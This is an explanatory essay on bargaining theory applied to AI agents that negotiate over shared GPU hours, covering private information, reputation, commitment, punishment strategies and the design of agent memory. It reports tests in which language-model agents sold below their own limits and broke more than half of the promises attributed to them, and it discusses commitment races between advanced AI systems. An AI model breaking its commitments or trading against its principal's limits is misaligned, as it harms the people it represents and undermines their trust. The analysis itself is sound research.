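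In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved a general version of this result. If the two values can fall anywhere in ranges that overlap, no voluntary procedure completes every worthwhile sale without outside money. Better messages don't help, because any exchange of messages could be replaced by a broker who asks the agents for their values and then carries out the strategies they would have used. If those strategies were already the agents' best, neither agent would gain by lying to the broker.

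When both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 credits, the best possible procedure completes a sale only if A's value is at least 25 credits above C's. The agents can achieve this with a simple game in which both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if A's price is at least as high as C's. In equilibrium, C asks for 25 credits plus two thirds of its value, and A bids 8.3 credits plus two thirds of its value. If the block is worth 40 to C and 60 to A, C asks for 51.7 and A bids 48.3, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 20 credits. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail in this way, but these are the sales with the smallest gains, so the agents lose only about 16% of the total possible gain.

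The theorem applies only when the agents can't be sure that a deal is worthwhile. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes this condition when it restates the theorem. If A and B divide 100 hours and each has a private fallback worth at most 50, an equal split gives each at least as much as its fallback. If either fallback could be as high as 70, the agents can no longer be sure that any split beats walking away, and the problem returns. In the supply-chain test, the buyer had private information about demand, but trade was always worthwhile, so the theorem did not apply.

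The problem also shrinks in larger markets. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. It also cites a 1991 result by McAfee that two traders can sometimes trade efficiently if the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party covers any shortfall. A company that owns the cluster could be that third party, but in the example with values from 0 to 100, it would have to add at least 16.7 credits per negotiation, as much as the average gain from trade.

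### Do AI agents miss deals for this reason?

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 haggle over household goods and other items. Each agent had a private price limit and could look up the item's past price range. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, in 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds each. In two thirds of the negotiations, both sides' limits allowed a deal.

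When a worthwhile deal existed, the models' average success rates ranged from 86% to 98%, depending on the model and its role. These rates are not directly comparable with the theoretical example, because the limits followed a different pattern and the prompts contained advice on strategy. In the theory, agents miss deals by holding out for a better price, but the models' failures don't seem to fit that explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, yet it completed the fewest deals and got only 24% of the gain when it traded. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost and then lowered its price. It got the largest share in both roles and completed the most deals.

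Some agents also made deals they should have refused. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of negotiations with o3 as the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. The theory allows for missed deals, but it assumes that no agent accepts a loss. These losses are a reason to have ordinary code check each deal against the agent's limit before the deal becomes binding.

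Bergemann and colleagues also found a trade-off between getting a good price and getting a deal. Training small Qwen models on examples of negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gain but reduced the number of deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but reduced their share somewhat.

### A small chance that the other side never gives in

The agents might know all the payoffs but not whether their opponent is willing to compromise. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) adds this uncertainty to Rubinstein's model. Each agent has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it makes one fixed demand and never accepts less. A flexible agent can then benefit from pretending to be stubborn.

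Suppose A and B each demand 60 of 100 hours. Either can give in at any moment and take the 40 hours that the other's demand leaves. Levin (2006), in his lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares this to a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to quit.

Write αA and αB for the fractions that A and B demand, and rA and rB for their impatience, the rate at which their shares lose value. Let λB be the rate at which B gives in. If A waits a moment longer, it risks losing a little of the share 1 − αB that it could take now. In return, it has a small chance that B gives in, which would raise A's share from 1 − αB to αA, a gain of αA + αB − 1. In equilibrium a flexible agent gives in at a random time, so it must be indifferent between giving in now and waiting a moment longer:

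λB × (αA + αB − 1) = rA × (1 − αB)

The same reasoning applies to the other agent. With *i* as the agent that may give in and *j* as its opponent, the rate is

λi = rj(1 − αi) / (αi + αj − 1)

Each agent concedes at a rate just high enough to keep the opponent waiting, so the rate depends on the opponent's impatience. If both agents demand 0.6 and r = 0.1 per hour, the rate is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per hour. Each agent then has about an 18% chance of giving in during any hour, and the first concession comes after about two and a half hours on average.

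The longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If the chance starts at 1%, it rises to about 7% after ten hours. After 23 hours it reaches 100%, because by then any flexible agent would have given in.

Because of this delay, a flexible agent does no better on average than if it had given in at the start. Each can expect the equivalent of 40 hours, so together they lose a fifth of the block, even though there is a 98% chance that both are flexible.

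The result changes if one side is less patient. If B's impatience is 0.2 and A's is still 0.1, A gives in at a rate of 0.4 and B at 0.2, so A's continued resistance becomes convincing evidence of stubbornness twice as fast as B's. B can keep pace only by often giving in at the very start, so that when it does resist, it is more likely to be stubborn. B gives in immediately 90% of the time if each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and 99% of the time if that chance is one in 10,000.

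More generally, Abreu and Gul proved that delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero. If the agents can also imitate many different stubborn demands, their shares become inversely proportional to their impatience. Two equally patient agents then get half each, and an agent half as impatient as its opponent gets two thirds. Rubinstein's model gives the same split when offers come quickly, but Abreu and Gul's result doesn't depend on the exact order of offers, as long as both sides can make them often.

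People seem to understand the value of appearing stubborn. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) added stubborn types to a laboratory bargaining experiment, and participants imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts. Some, however, conceded in their opening demands.

### Doubts about the other side's beliefs

Agents can also disagree about how the game will continue. Muhamet Yildiz studied bargainers who are each optimistic about their chance of making the next offer. Suppose a draw picks the proposer in each of two rounds, with δ = 0.9, and both A and B believe they have an 80% chance of proposing in the last round. The last proposer takes all 100 hours, so each agent expects waiting for that round to be worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 hours now. No proposal can give both of them 72 hours, so they fail to agree in the first round.

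In longer games, however, lasting optimism can produce immediate agreement, as Yildiz proved in 2003. If there is no last round and both agents always expect an 80% chance of proposing, refusing is worth only about 47 hours to each of them. Each agent still expects to propose next, but it knows that its optimistic opponent will demand a large share for agreeing. This makes proposing less valuable, so the agents can settle at once.

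In Yildiz's model, both agents know they disagree. Yossi Feinberg and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2005) studied a case where one agent doesn't know what the other believes. A seller makes all the offers, and only the buyer knows whether it values the goods highly. If this is the only uncertainty and the seller can revise its price quickly, the buyer can wait for a low price, so the seller soon offers one. But suppose the seller may have private information that makes it confident the buyer's value is high. A confident seller would keep the price up, and a seller without that information can imitate it. The buyer then can't tell whether waiting will bring a lower price. Feinberg and Skrzypacz showed that the buyer's uncertainty about the seller's beliefs can cause delay however fast the seller makes offers.

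Agents may delay agreement even when neither has private information about payoffs. Amanda Friedenberg (2019) studied bargainers who know all the payoffs and become uncertain about each other's play only after a surprise. An agent may hold back a good early offer for fear that the other side would then expect a better one. If A expects B to accept 45 hours tomorrow, offering 45 today might lead B to hold out for 55.

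### Confirmations over an unreliable channel

Agents could try to remove such doubts by sending each other information and confirming receipt. Ariel Rubinstein's *electronic mail game* (1989) shows why this never creates common knowledge if messages can get lost.

Suppose A and B can each keep their own GPU-hours or commit them to a joint job. On most days the job would fail. On rare good days, when the right machines are free, each agent gains 10 hours if both commit, but an agent that commits alone loses 20. Only A can see which kind of day it is. On a good day, A's system automatically sends B a message. B's system confirms it, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

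If B receives nothing, it is almost certainly an ordinary day, so B keeps its hours. If A has sent the first message but received no confirmation, either A's message got lost, which has a 1% chance, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, which has a 0.99% chance. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B keeps its hours. Committing would therefore give A slightly more than a one-in-two chance of losing 20 hours and, at best, a slightly smaller chance of gaining 10, so A keeps its hours too.

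Suppose B has received A's message and sent a confirmation, but hears nothing more. B's confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than A's reply. If the confirmation was lost, A is in the position just described and won't commit, so B won't either. The same argument applies after any number of messages, so the agents never run the joint job, even when 20 confirmations have arrived.

Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave this way, and thought it hard to imagine someone holding back after seeing 17 messages. The argument holds only if each agent follows every step and believes the other does too. But it explains why a shared announcement can do more than a long private exchange. If the company posts the state of the machines on a page that both agents must load before they choose, neither has to wonder which confirmation was the last to arrive.

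### Doubts about how others reason

A proposer may know every payoff and rule but not how far ahead the others think. Agranov and colleagues tested the effect of this uncertainty with students at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine. Groups of three divided a prize over one, two or three rounds, and a proposal needed two votes to pass. Students played each version of the game 15 or 20 times in changing groups, and the results below come from the second half of those games.

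| Rounds | Fallbacks, as shares of the prize | Predicted share | Caltech | Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% for the proposer and one voter, 90% for the other voter | 95% | 70% | 61% |
| 2 | 5% for each of the two proposers, 90% for the third player | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | Nothing for anyone | 100% | 50% | 43% |

The last columns show how much first proposers kept on average when their proposal passed. Players knew both proposers from the start in the two-round game, but learned each proposer's identity only one round ahead in the three-round game.

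The three games should produce almost the same result. In the last round of the three-round game, the proposer can take everything. The two-round game replaces that round with a fallback of 90% for one player, and the one-round game replaces the second round in the same way. In effect, the researchers did some of the backward reasoning for the players in the shorter games. The first proposer's share fell as the players had to do more of this reasoning themselves.

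Part of the difficulty was finding the voter who should accept the smallest share. In the one-round game this is plainly the voter with the 5% fallback, and 99% of Irvine proposers who sought just one partner chose that voter. In the two-round game it is the voter with the 90% fallback, because the next proposer would leave that voter out. About two thirds of the Irvine proposers who sought one partner picked the wrong one, compared with 12% at Caltech. In the three-round game with different first and second proposers, the error rate was 25% at Caltech and 46% at Irvine, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

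Voters had trouble too. In the one-round game, those in a strong position were much more likely to reject a given share than those in a weak one. At Irvine, this difference disappeared in the three-round game, and voters began to reject unequal proposals more often. Inequality had no measurable effect on votes in the one-round game, so a general dislike of it can't explain the pattern by itself.

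Given how people voted, equal splits were close to a selfish proposer's best option. Agranov and colleagues estimated that the most profitable proposal at Irvine was to keep 73% of the prize in the one-round game, 59% in the two-round game and 51% in the three-round game, giving the rest to one voter and nothing to the other.

A short calculation shows why uncertainty can lead to an equal split with one partner. Suppose a proposer knows so little about a voter that each additional point it offers raises the chance of a yes vote by the same amount. If it offers a fraction *x* and expects a fraction *d* after a failed vote, its expected gain from making the offer is proportional to

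x × (1 − x − d)

This is largest at x = (1 − d)/2. A proposer that expects nothing after a failed vote should offer half the prize, and one that expects 20% should offer 40%.

The experiment also tested Ali and colleagues' prediction that the proposer gains power when everyone knows who proposes next. In the three-round game, they predicted that announcing the next proposer would raise the first proposer's share from 67% to 100%. At Irvine, first proposers kept between 41% and 44% whether the players knew who would propose next, could rule out one person, or had no information about it.

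The cause is less certain because the games differed in more than length. In the one-round game, players could immediately see who was weak from the unequal fallbacks, whereas everyone had the same fallback in the three-round game. Students also played the one-round game before the two-round game in the same session. Still, the pattern appeared at both universities, and Caltech students, who have stronger mathematical skills on average, came closer to the theory.

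The experiment doesn't show whether talk would have reduced the confusion. Agranov and colleagues ran small pilots with chat, in games with discounting and no fixed last round, but the paper doesn't report the results. In Agranov and Tergiman's earlier experiment, voters told proposers what they would accept, so proposers had less need to work it out. Chat might help in the three-round game too, unless voters misjudge their own position and ask for too much.

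### Agents with different prompts

The five teams' agents could have all of these doubts at once. Each team may write its own prompt, choose its own model and set its own budget. Even if every prompt contains the same rules, an agent that sees only its own prompt can't know this. The company could easily remove the doubt about the rules by sending all five agents one copy of them, with a statement that everyone has received the same text.

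Hidden instructions are harder to deal with. A team can make its agent stubborn by adding a sentence that forbids it from accepting less than 60 hours. The other agents then have to consider that any opponent may have such an instruction, and agents without one can pretend to have it. Abreu and Gul's model describes this situation, except that here the owners' choices determine how common stubbornness is. If giving in to stubborn agents becomes normal, more owners will have a reason to write the instruction.

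A deadline that only one side knows about can waste the whole resource. Suppose A and B alternate offers with δ = 0.9, and B has only enough tokens left to make one offer, in round two. If A knew round two was the last, it would offer B 90 hours in round one. But A thinks the bargaining has no last round and offers 47.4. If B refuses and then offers A only 1 hour, A will refuse, expecting to propose again. B's tokens run out and both get nothing. B should therefore accept the 47.4 hours unless it can prove its deadline is real. Announcing the deadline won't help, because an agent with plenty of tokens would say the same thing.

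Copies of one model might be less uncertain about how their opponent reasons, because they share their training and each can consider what it would do in the other's position. They still don't know the opponent's prompt, its owner's fallback if they reach no deal, or how many tokens it has left. The copies must also know that they are copies, and an opponent's claim to be the same model may be false.

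The test results don't suggest that copies of a model understand each other perfectly. In Ali's study, one model played all three roles and the payoffs were public, but its proposers still missed deals that would have helped every group. In tests by Bergemann and colleagues, the seller got 68% of the gain when o3 bargained with itself, while two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split it almost equally. Copies that reason in the same way evidently don't always split the gain equally if they have different roles.

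### Committing before knowing the other's commitment

So far, agents have either been stubborn or pretended to be. More advanced agents might choose to be stubborn and prove it to others. In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, published a model of this possibility in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. The model divides an interaction between two agents into a period before bargaining and the bargaining itself.

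Before bargaining, each agent can commit to a rule for what it will demand and what it will do if the talks fail. It can also open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or spend the time preparing. Bargaining starts once each agent knows the other's rule. If their demands are compatible, the agents split the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each does what it committed to do if the talks failed, which may mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

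An agent might prefer not to know what the other has committed to. In the earlier game, A and B each demand 40 or 60 of 100 hours and get nothing if both demand 60. If they can lock in their demands and B learns that A has locked in 60, B's best response is 40. If A knows that B isn't looking, locking in 60 can't influence B, so A has less reason to do it. B could therefore gain by refusing to look at A's demand, but A might also refuse to look at B's.

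An agent that chooses without looking is guaranteed 40 hours if it demands 40. If it demands 60, it gets 60 unless the other agent also demands 60. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent demands 60. Demanding 60 is better on average if 60 × (1 − *q*) is more than 40, which means *q* is below one third. If both agents estimate *q* at one quarter, both demand 60 and get nothing. Each chose correctly given its estimate, but the estimates were wrong. This is why DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, in which each correctly anticipates what the other does.

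### What verification would change

In the theory, D's threat to vote no on anything below 100 hours was not credible, because D would back down when its vote was decisive. If D could prove that it was unable to back down, the threat would work under unanimity. Under majority rule, the proposer could leave D out and seek two other votes, so the commitment would probably hurt D.

Verification would also let agents make commitments that depend on each other. A might submit a program that demands 50 hours if B's program is identical and 60 otherwise. If B submits the same program, they split the block evenly, and neither can gain by switching to another program. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 for players who submit programs that can read one another. It doesn't settle the division, because similar pairs of programs could support a split of 60 to 40, and the agents still have to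 choose compatible ones.

The agents could also agree on a clause that takes effect only when their demands clash. In the example with demands of 40 and 60, they might agree to take 30 hours each instead of nothing if both demand 60. This makes a clash less harmful but also makes the higher demand more attractive. Demanding 60 now yields more hours on average than demanding 40 whenever *q* is below two thirds, instead of one third. A useful clause would have to exclude an agent that raised its demand because of the clause, and the other side would have to be able to check this.

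Ways to check such things are still mostly speculative. DiGiovanni lists several capabilities that agents might develop: tools for reading a model's internal workings, training that gives a model a substitute goal, and software that separates a demand from a renegotiation clause. An agent can already show another the code of a simple program with a fixed demand, and a trusted host could confirm that this program is being run. A language model is much harder to verify because showing its prompt doesn't prove how it will respond to every argument.

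### Objections to the commitment model

The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information about payoffs. DiGiovanni acknowledges that both assumptions are unrealistic but expects them to have little effect on which remedies are most promising. They can still greatly change how much each side gets. In Abreu and Gul's model, a 1% doubt about whether a demand is binding can make the agents lose a fifth of the resource or make the less patient side give in at once.

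Dropping equilibrium also makes the model hard to test. If the agents may hold almost any reasonable beliefs about each other, then agreement at 50 hours each, a split of 60 to 40 and a complete breakdown can all fit the model. It identifies ways in which capable agents could fail to agree, but estimating how often they would requires evidence about their beliefs. Current AI models are also very different from the agents it describes. In the single-round tests by Shi and colleagues, they broke more than half of the promises attributed to them.

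The restriction to two agents matters most for the running example. An agent that locks in a high demand against a single opponent may force that opponent to concede, but a proposer who needs only three of five votes can seek another agent's vote instead. The company could also refuse to honor commitments that agents made before it announced the rules, though if the agents represented separate companies, there might be nobody with the authority to do this.

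## When agents remember and respond to past play

The proposer's 170-hour share in the running example depends on stationarity, the assumption that agents ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Under that assumption, the proposer must offer an agent 40 hours to win its vote. If agents can respond to the past, the number of hours needed depends on how they respond. If they are also patient enough, any division of the 250 hours can be an equilibrium. Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems* because the first one was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it.

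### Punishing a greedy proposer

Baron and Ferejohn proved such a result for their own voting game. Suppose the five agents expect an equal split of 50 hours each, and the draw picks A. A instead proposes 170 hours for itself, 40 each for B and C, and nothing for D and E. The others can respond like this:

1. B, D and E vote no, so the proposal fails and 200 hours remain.
2. The next proposer, whoever it is, offers B 80 hours and D and E 60 each, and leaves A with nothing.
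3. B, D and E vote yes.
4. If the next proposer suggests anything else, the agents treat it as they treated A. Three others vote no, and the proposer after that leaves it out.

No agent gains by departing from this plan. B gives up 40 hours to get 80. A ends up with nothing, so it would have done better to propose the equal split. If the draw picks C in the second round, the plan requires C to propose a division that gives it nothing. C has no reason to propose anything else, because it would then be the next agent left out.

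The same threats could also support unequal divisions, even one that gives E all 250 hours. Proposing that division would get A nothing, but so would proposing any other.

The agents must be patient enough that the hours left after a failed vote can compensate those who voted no. Baron and Ferejohn require at least five agents and a δ above (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)). The threshold is 0.875 for five agents, which is higher than the running example's δ of 0.8, and 0.53 for 51 agents.

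However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the plan above also works at δ = 0.8. The hardest proposal to block is for A to keep almost nothing and offer the other four nearly 62.5 hours each. Three of them would give up at most 187.5 hours by voting no, and the remaining 200 hours are enough to give each of them more. With five agents, the plan works whenever δ is above 0.75. The prediction of 170 hours therefore requires stationarity even in the running example.

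One weakness of the plan is that agents must know the record of past play. If δ partly reflects a legislator's chance of re-election, some members in the next round will be new and may not know whom to punish. The plan also gives C no positive reason to carry out the punishment, since C gets nothing either way.

### Three agents who must all agree

With three agents and majority voting, this plan fails if delay shrinks the resource at all. A could offer the other two almost half each, and the smaller total in the next round could not give both of them more. Under unanimity, however, one refusal blocks a proposal, so only one agent has to be compensated for refusing.

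Avner Shaked and Maria Herrero worked out the unanimity case in the 1980s. Ray's *Binding Agreements I* (2006) presents a version in which the first agent to refuse a proposal makes the next one. If A, B and C divide 100 hours with a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the proposer gets 38.5 hours in the stationary equilibrium and the others get 30.8 each.

Now suppose the agents expect A to propose 10 hours for itself, 20 for B and 70 for C. If A proposes anything else, either B or C gets 50 hours or less. That agent refuses, asks for all 100 hours in the next round, and gets them. Getting 100 hours next round is worth 80 hours to it now, so it does better by refusing, and A gets nothing.

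The other two accept a share of zero in that round because refusing would not help them. An agent that refuses when it should accept becomes the next proposer, but whatever it proposes, one of the others gets at most half. That agent then refuses and takes everything.

Ray shows that these threats work if δ is above 1/(n − 1), or 0.5 for three agents. For two agents, δ would have to be above 1, which is impossible. A proposer with only one opponent can offer that opponent nearly everything, and no later reward could make refusing worthwhile. This is why Rubinstein's two-agent game has a single prediction even without assuming stationarity.

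Bargaining may no longer have a single predicted outcome if the two agents also deal with each other outside it. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that such dealings generally create several equilibria, some of them wasteful, even when information is perfect. For example, if A and B share a server between offers, B could slow down A's jobs after a bad offer. The range of possible outcomes is still narrower than in an ordinary repeated game.

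### The case for simple strategies

Stationarity gives a single prediction, and another argument for it is that simple strategies are easier to learn and follow. David Baron and Ehud Kalai argued in 1993 that the stationary equilibrium is the simplest one in the voting game. An agent following it only needs to know how large a share it must offer to win a vote, whereas the punishment plan also requires it to keep track of which agents to exclude as punishment.

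How well this defense works depends on how simplicity is measured. One measure is the number of situations a strategy has to distinguish. Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, points out that Shaked's strategies have to distinguish only one more situation than there are players. With three agents, the four situations would be the expected division and three punishments, each giving everything to a different agent.

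Kalyan Chatterjee and Hamid Sabourian used a different measure of complexity in 2000. They counted one strategy as more complex than another if the two were identical except that the first sometimes used information from outside the current stage of bargaining. According to Okbay, this removed some equilibria but still left more than one. Justifying stationarity by agents' limited ability therefore also requires assuming that agents who could coordinate on many equilibria will settle on the simplest.

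Agents with short memories can also reach many different outcomes in equilibrium. In *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017) studied agents that respond only to the current round and the one before it. If these agents are patient enough, any division can be proposed and accepted at once in some subgame perfect equilibrium. Endless delay can also be an equilibrium. One round of memory can be enough because an agent that sees a failed proposal knows whom to leave out.

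Okbay's master's thesis had claimed the opposite for the unanimity game, that one round of memory leaves only the stationary outcome. If both works mean the same thing by memory, they can't both be right. Herings and colleagues published their result later, in a peer-reviewed journal, so it is probably more reliable.

### How people treat a failed proposer

People respond to past play. In *The Timing of Communication and Retaliation in Bargaining*, Baranski and Haas (2022) had 186 participants in New York divide $30 in groups of three by majority vote. The money kept its full value after a failed vote. Players kept their identification numbers until their group agreed, and everyone could see who had proposed what. Some groups could not send messages, some could send them before each proposal, and some could send them both before each proposal and during the vote.

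When a first proposal failed and the draw picked one of the voters to propose next, that voter had to choose whether to offer a share to the first proposer or the other voter. Under stationarity, both should have the same chance of getting a share. The table shows what they actually got.

| Messages | Average offer to failed proposer | Average offer to other voter | Failed proposer offered anything | Other voter offered anything |
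|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.20 | $10.33 | 45% | 80% |
| Before the proposal | $1.45 | $12.64 | 14% | 93% |
| Before the proposal and during the vote | $1.47 | $13.14 | 18% | 94% |

(The figures also include later rounds that followed another failed vote.)

Messages made retaliation much stronger. Voters often used them to plan a coalition against the proposer. After such discussions, failed proposers received offers averaging $0.85, compared with $2.97 when voters had not discussed a coalition. In Baranski and Kagel's experiment, most blocking pacts had collapsed because a voter accepted the proposer's offer, but the voters in New York usually left the proposer out once a vote had failed.

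Retaliation also gives voters more reason to refuse. If second proposals always pass, and a failed proposer who happens to propose again offers the voters an average amount, then in groups with messages before the proposal, a voter who refuses can expect about $12 and the failed proposer about $6. In the stationary equilibrium, each would expect $10. Voters' higher expected payoff may partly explain why proposers in these groups kept only $15.40 on average instead of the predicted $20.

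Messages sent before the proposal raised the share of agreements close to the stationary split of $20 and $10 from 9.5% to 35.8%. But they also made people respond more strongly to past play, so a split close to the prediction doesn't prove that people are using stationary strategies. The proposer's average share rose by only 80 cents, which could be due to chance and is much less than the increase in Baranski and Kagel's similar game.

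The experiment can't show whether voters were punishing proposers for failed offers or for greed, because proposers whose offers failed had probably been greedier than the rest. In either case, voters were responding to past play, so their behavior was not stationary.

### When today's split is tomorrow's fallback

The past also matters if a division stays in force until the group replaces it. Suppose the company gives out new hours every week, and last week's split applies again whenever a vote fails. Each agent's fallback is then its share from last week.

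*A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* analyzes such a situation and describes an equilibrium in which strategies can depend on the current division but not on how the group arrived at it. Eventually the proposer takes everything in every round, whatever the discount factor and the starting division. To see why this can continue, suppose A got all the hours last week and B is drawn to propose this week. C gets nothing this week whether A or B has the hours, so C has no reason to vote against giving them all to B.

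In *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari tested a game of this kind in a laboratory. They looked for *durable coalitions*, groups of players that support the same division from one period to the next. Such coalitions were more common and lasted longer when players could send messages. Public messages led to more coalitions of all players, and private messages to more bare-majority coalitions.

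These coalitions don't fit an equilibrium in which each new proposer takes everything. They might have lasted because players feared losing their place if they accepted a better offer, but habit or a sense of fairness could also have kept them together.

### Agreements that have to cover everyone

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models agreements that players can cancel or build into larger ones. Everyone an agreement covers must consent to it, and in one version any single member can cancel it. For example, if four teams can pool their clusters, those that sign a new agreement share the value it adds to what the agreements already in force provide. The next split therefore depends on current agreements but not on ones that have ended.

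Heitzig proves that once the players reach an agreement covering everyone, it lasts, however patient they are. They reach one if they are impatient enough, if there are only three of them, or if each prefers every agreement that covers everyone to every smaller arrangement. Otherwise they might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever.

In one four-player example with δ = 0.5, two pairs took turns forming and dissolving because every agreement covering all four players needed the consent of a player it disfavored. The example used an earlier, weaker definition of when a change is worth making. The current definition rules out cycles on a fixed schedule, but it is still unknown whether players could cycle at random.

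Automated negotiators may make agreement harder in this model because their rounds are short, so an agent loses little by holding out for a better share. High patience also satisfies the conditions for the punishments described above, so fast agents could have a wider range of equilibria than slow ones. These results are theoretical and assume that players can make side payments of any size.

### Choosing what AI agents remember

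Whether AI agents remember past play is largely a design choice. To punish a proposer, agents need a record of who proposed what, and the names in it must stay the same. A language model that starts each negotiation with a fresh context (the text it works from) has no such record unless someone supplies one. If the agents' names change between negotiations, a log can show that someone made a greedy proposal, but not which agent to leave out of the next deal.

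Clearing the context between negotiations does not guarantee stationary play, since agents can still punish a proposer within the same negotiation. To prevent this, the company would have to hide who made each failed proposal or rename the agents after every vote. Even then, an agent might recognize another by its requests or writing style. If team C resents last week's result, it can also tell its agent never to include A, even if the agent remembers nothing.

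Memory can be useful, though, because it gives agents a reason to keep promises. Suppose D can gain 10 hours on average by breaking a promise to accept 30. If the company gives out a new block of 250 hours each week, the others could leave D out of their coalitions while bargaining over the next block. D would then expect about 33 hours from that block instead of 50. Losing 17 hours next week outweighs gaining 10 now, unless D cares much less about next week than about this one.

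But the boycott also lowers the share D would accept to about 26 hours, while the others would each require about 43, so a proposer could keep 17 more hours by including D instead of one of them. The boycott holds only if the agents also punish those who break it, as in the fourth step of the punishment plan.

Agents with good memories could also use them to exclude others permanently. For example, three agents could take about 83 hours each from every block and threaten to replace any member that makes a deal with an outsider. So a company that wants fair splits can't rely on memory alone.

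The tests with language models offer only indirect evidence about memory. Agents kept more promises in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game than in Shi and colleagues' single-round games, but they may have done so for reasons other than memory. A direct test could repeat Baranski and Haas's comparison with AI agents, keeping names stable in one version and reshuffling them in another. If the agents left out failed proposers only when names were stable, they would be punishing particular agents for their past actions.

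If the company does keep a record, it should attach the record to the team rather than to the agent. Otherwise a team could escape punishment by replacing its agent with one under another name. A replacement agent can also read the whole log before its first vote, so it can know more about the past than a newly elected legislator does.

The company could also let a majority keep or replace the proposer after each block, an arrangement that Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman studied in 2020. The other agents could then punish a proposer by voting it out instead of agreeing on a boycott.

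Another option is to make failed votes destroy more of the block. If each one destroyed half, the remaining 125 hours would be too few to compensate three agents for rejecting a generous offer, so the five-agent punishment plan would fail. But the proposer could also win an agent's vote with fewer hours, and in the stationary equilibrium would keep 200 hours instead of 170.
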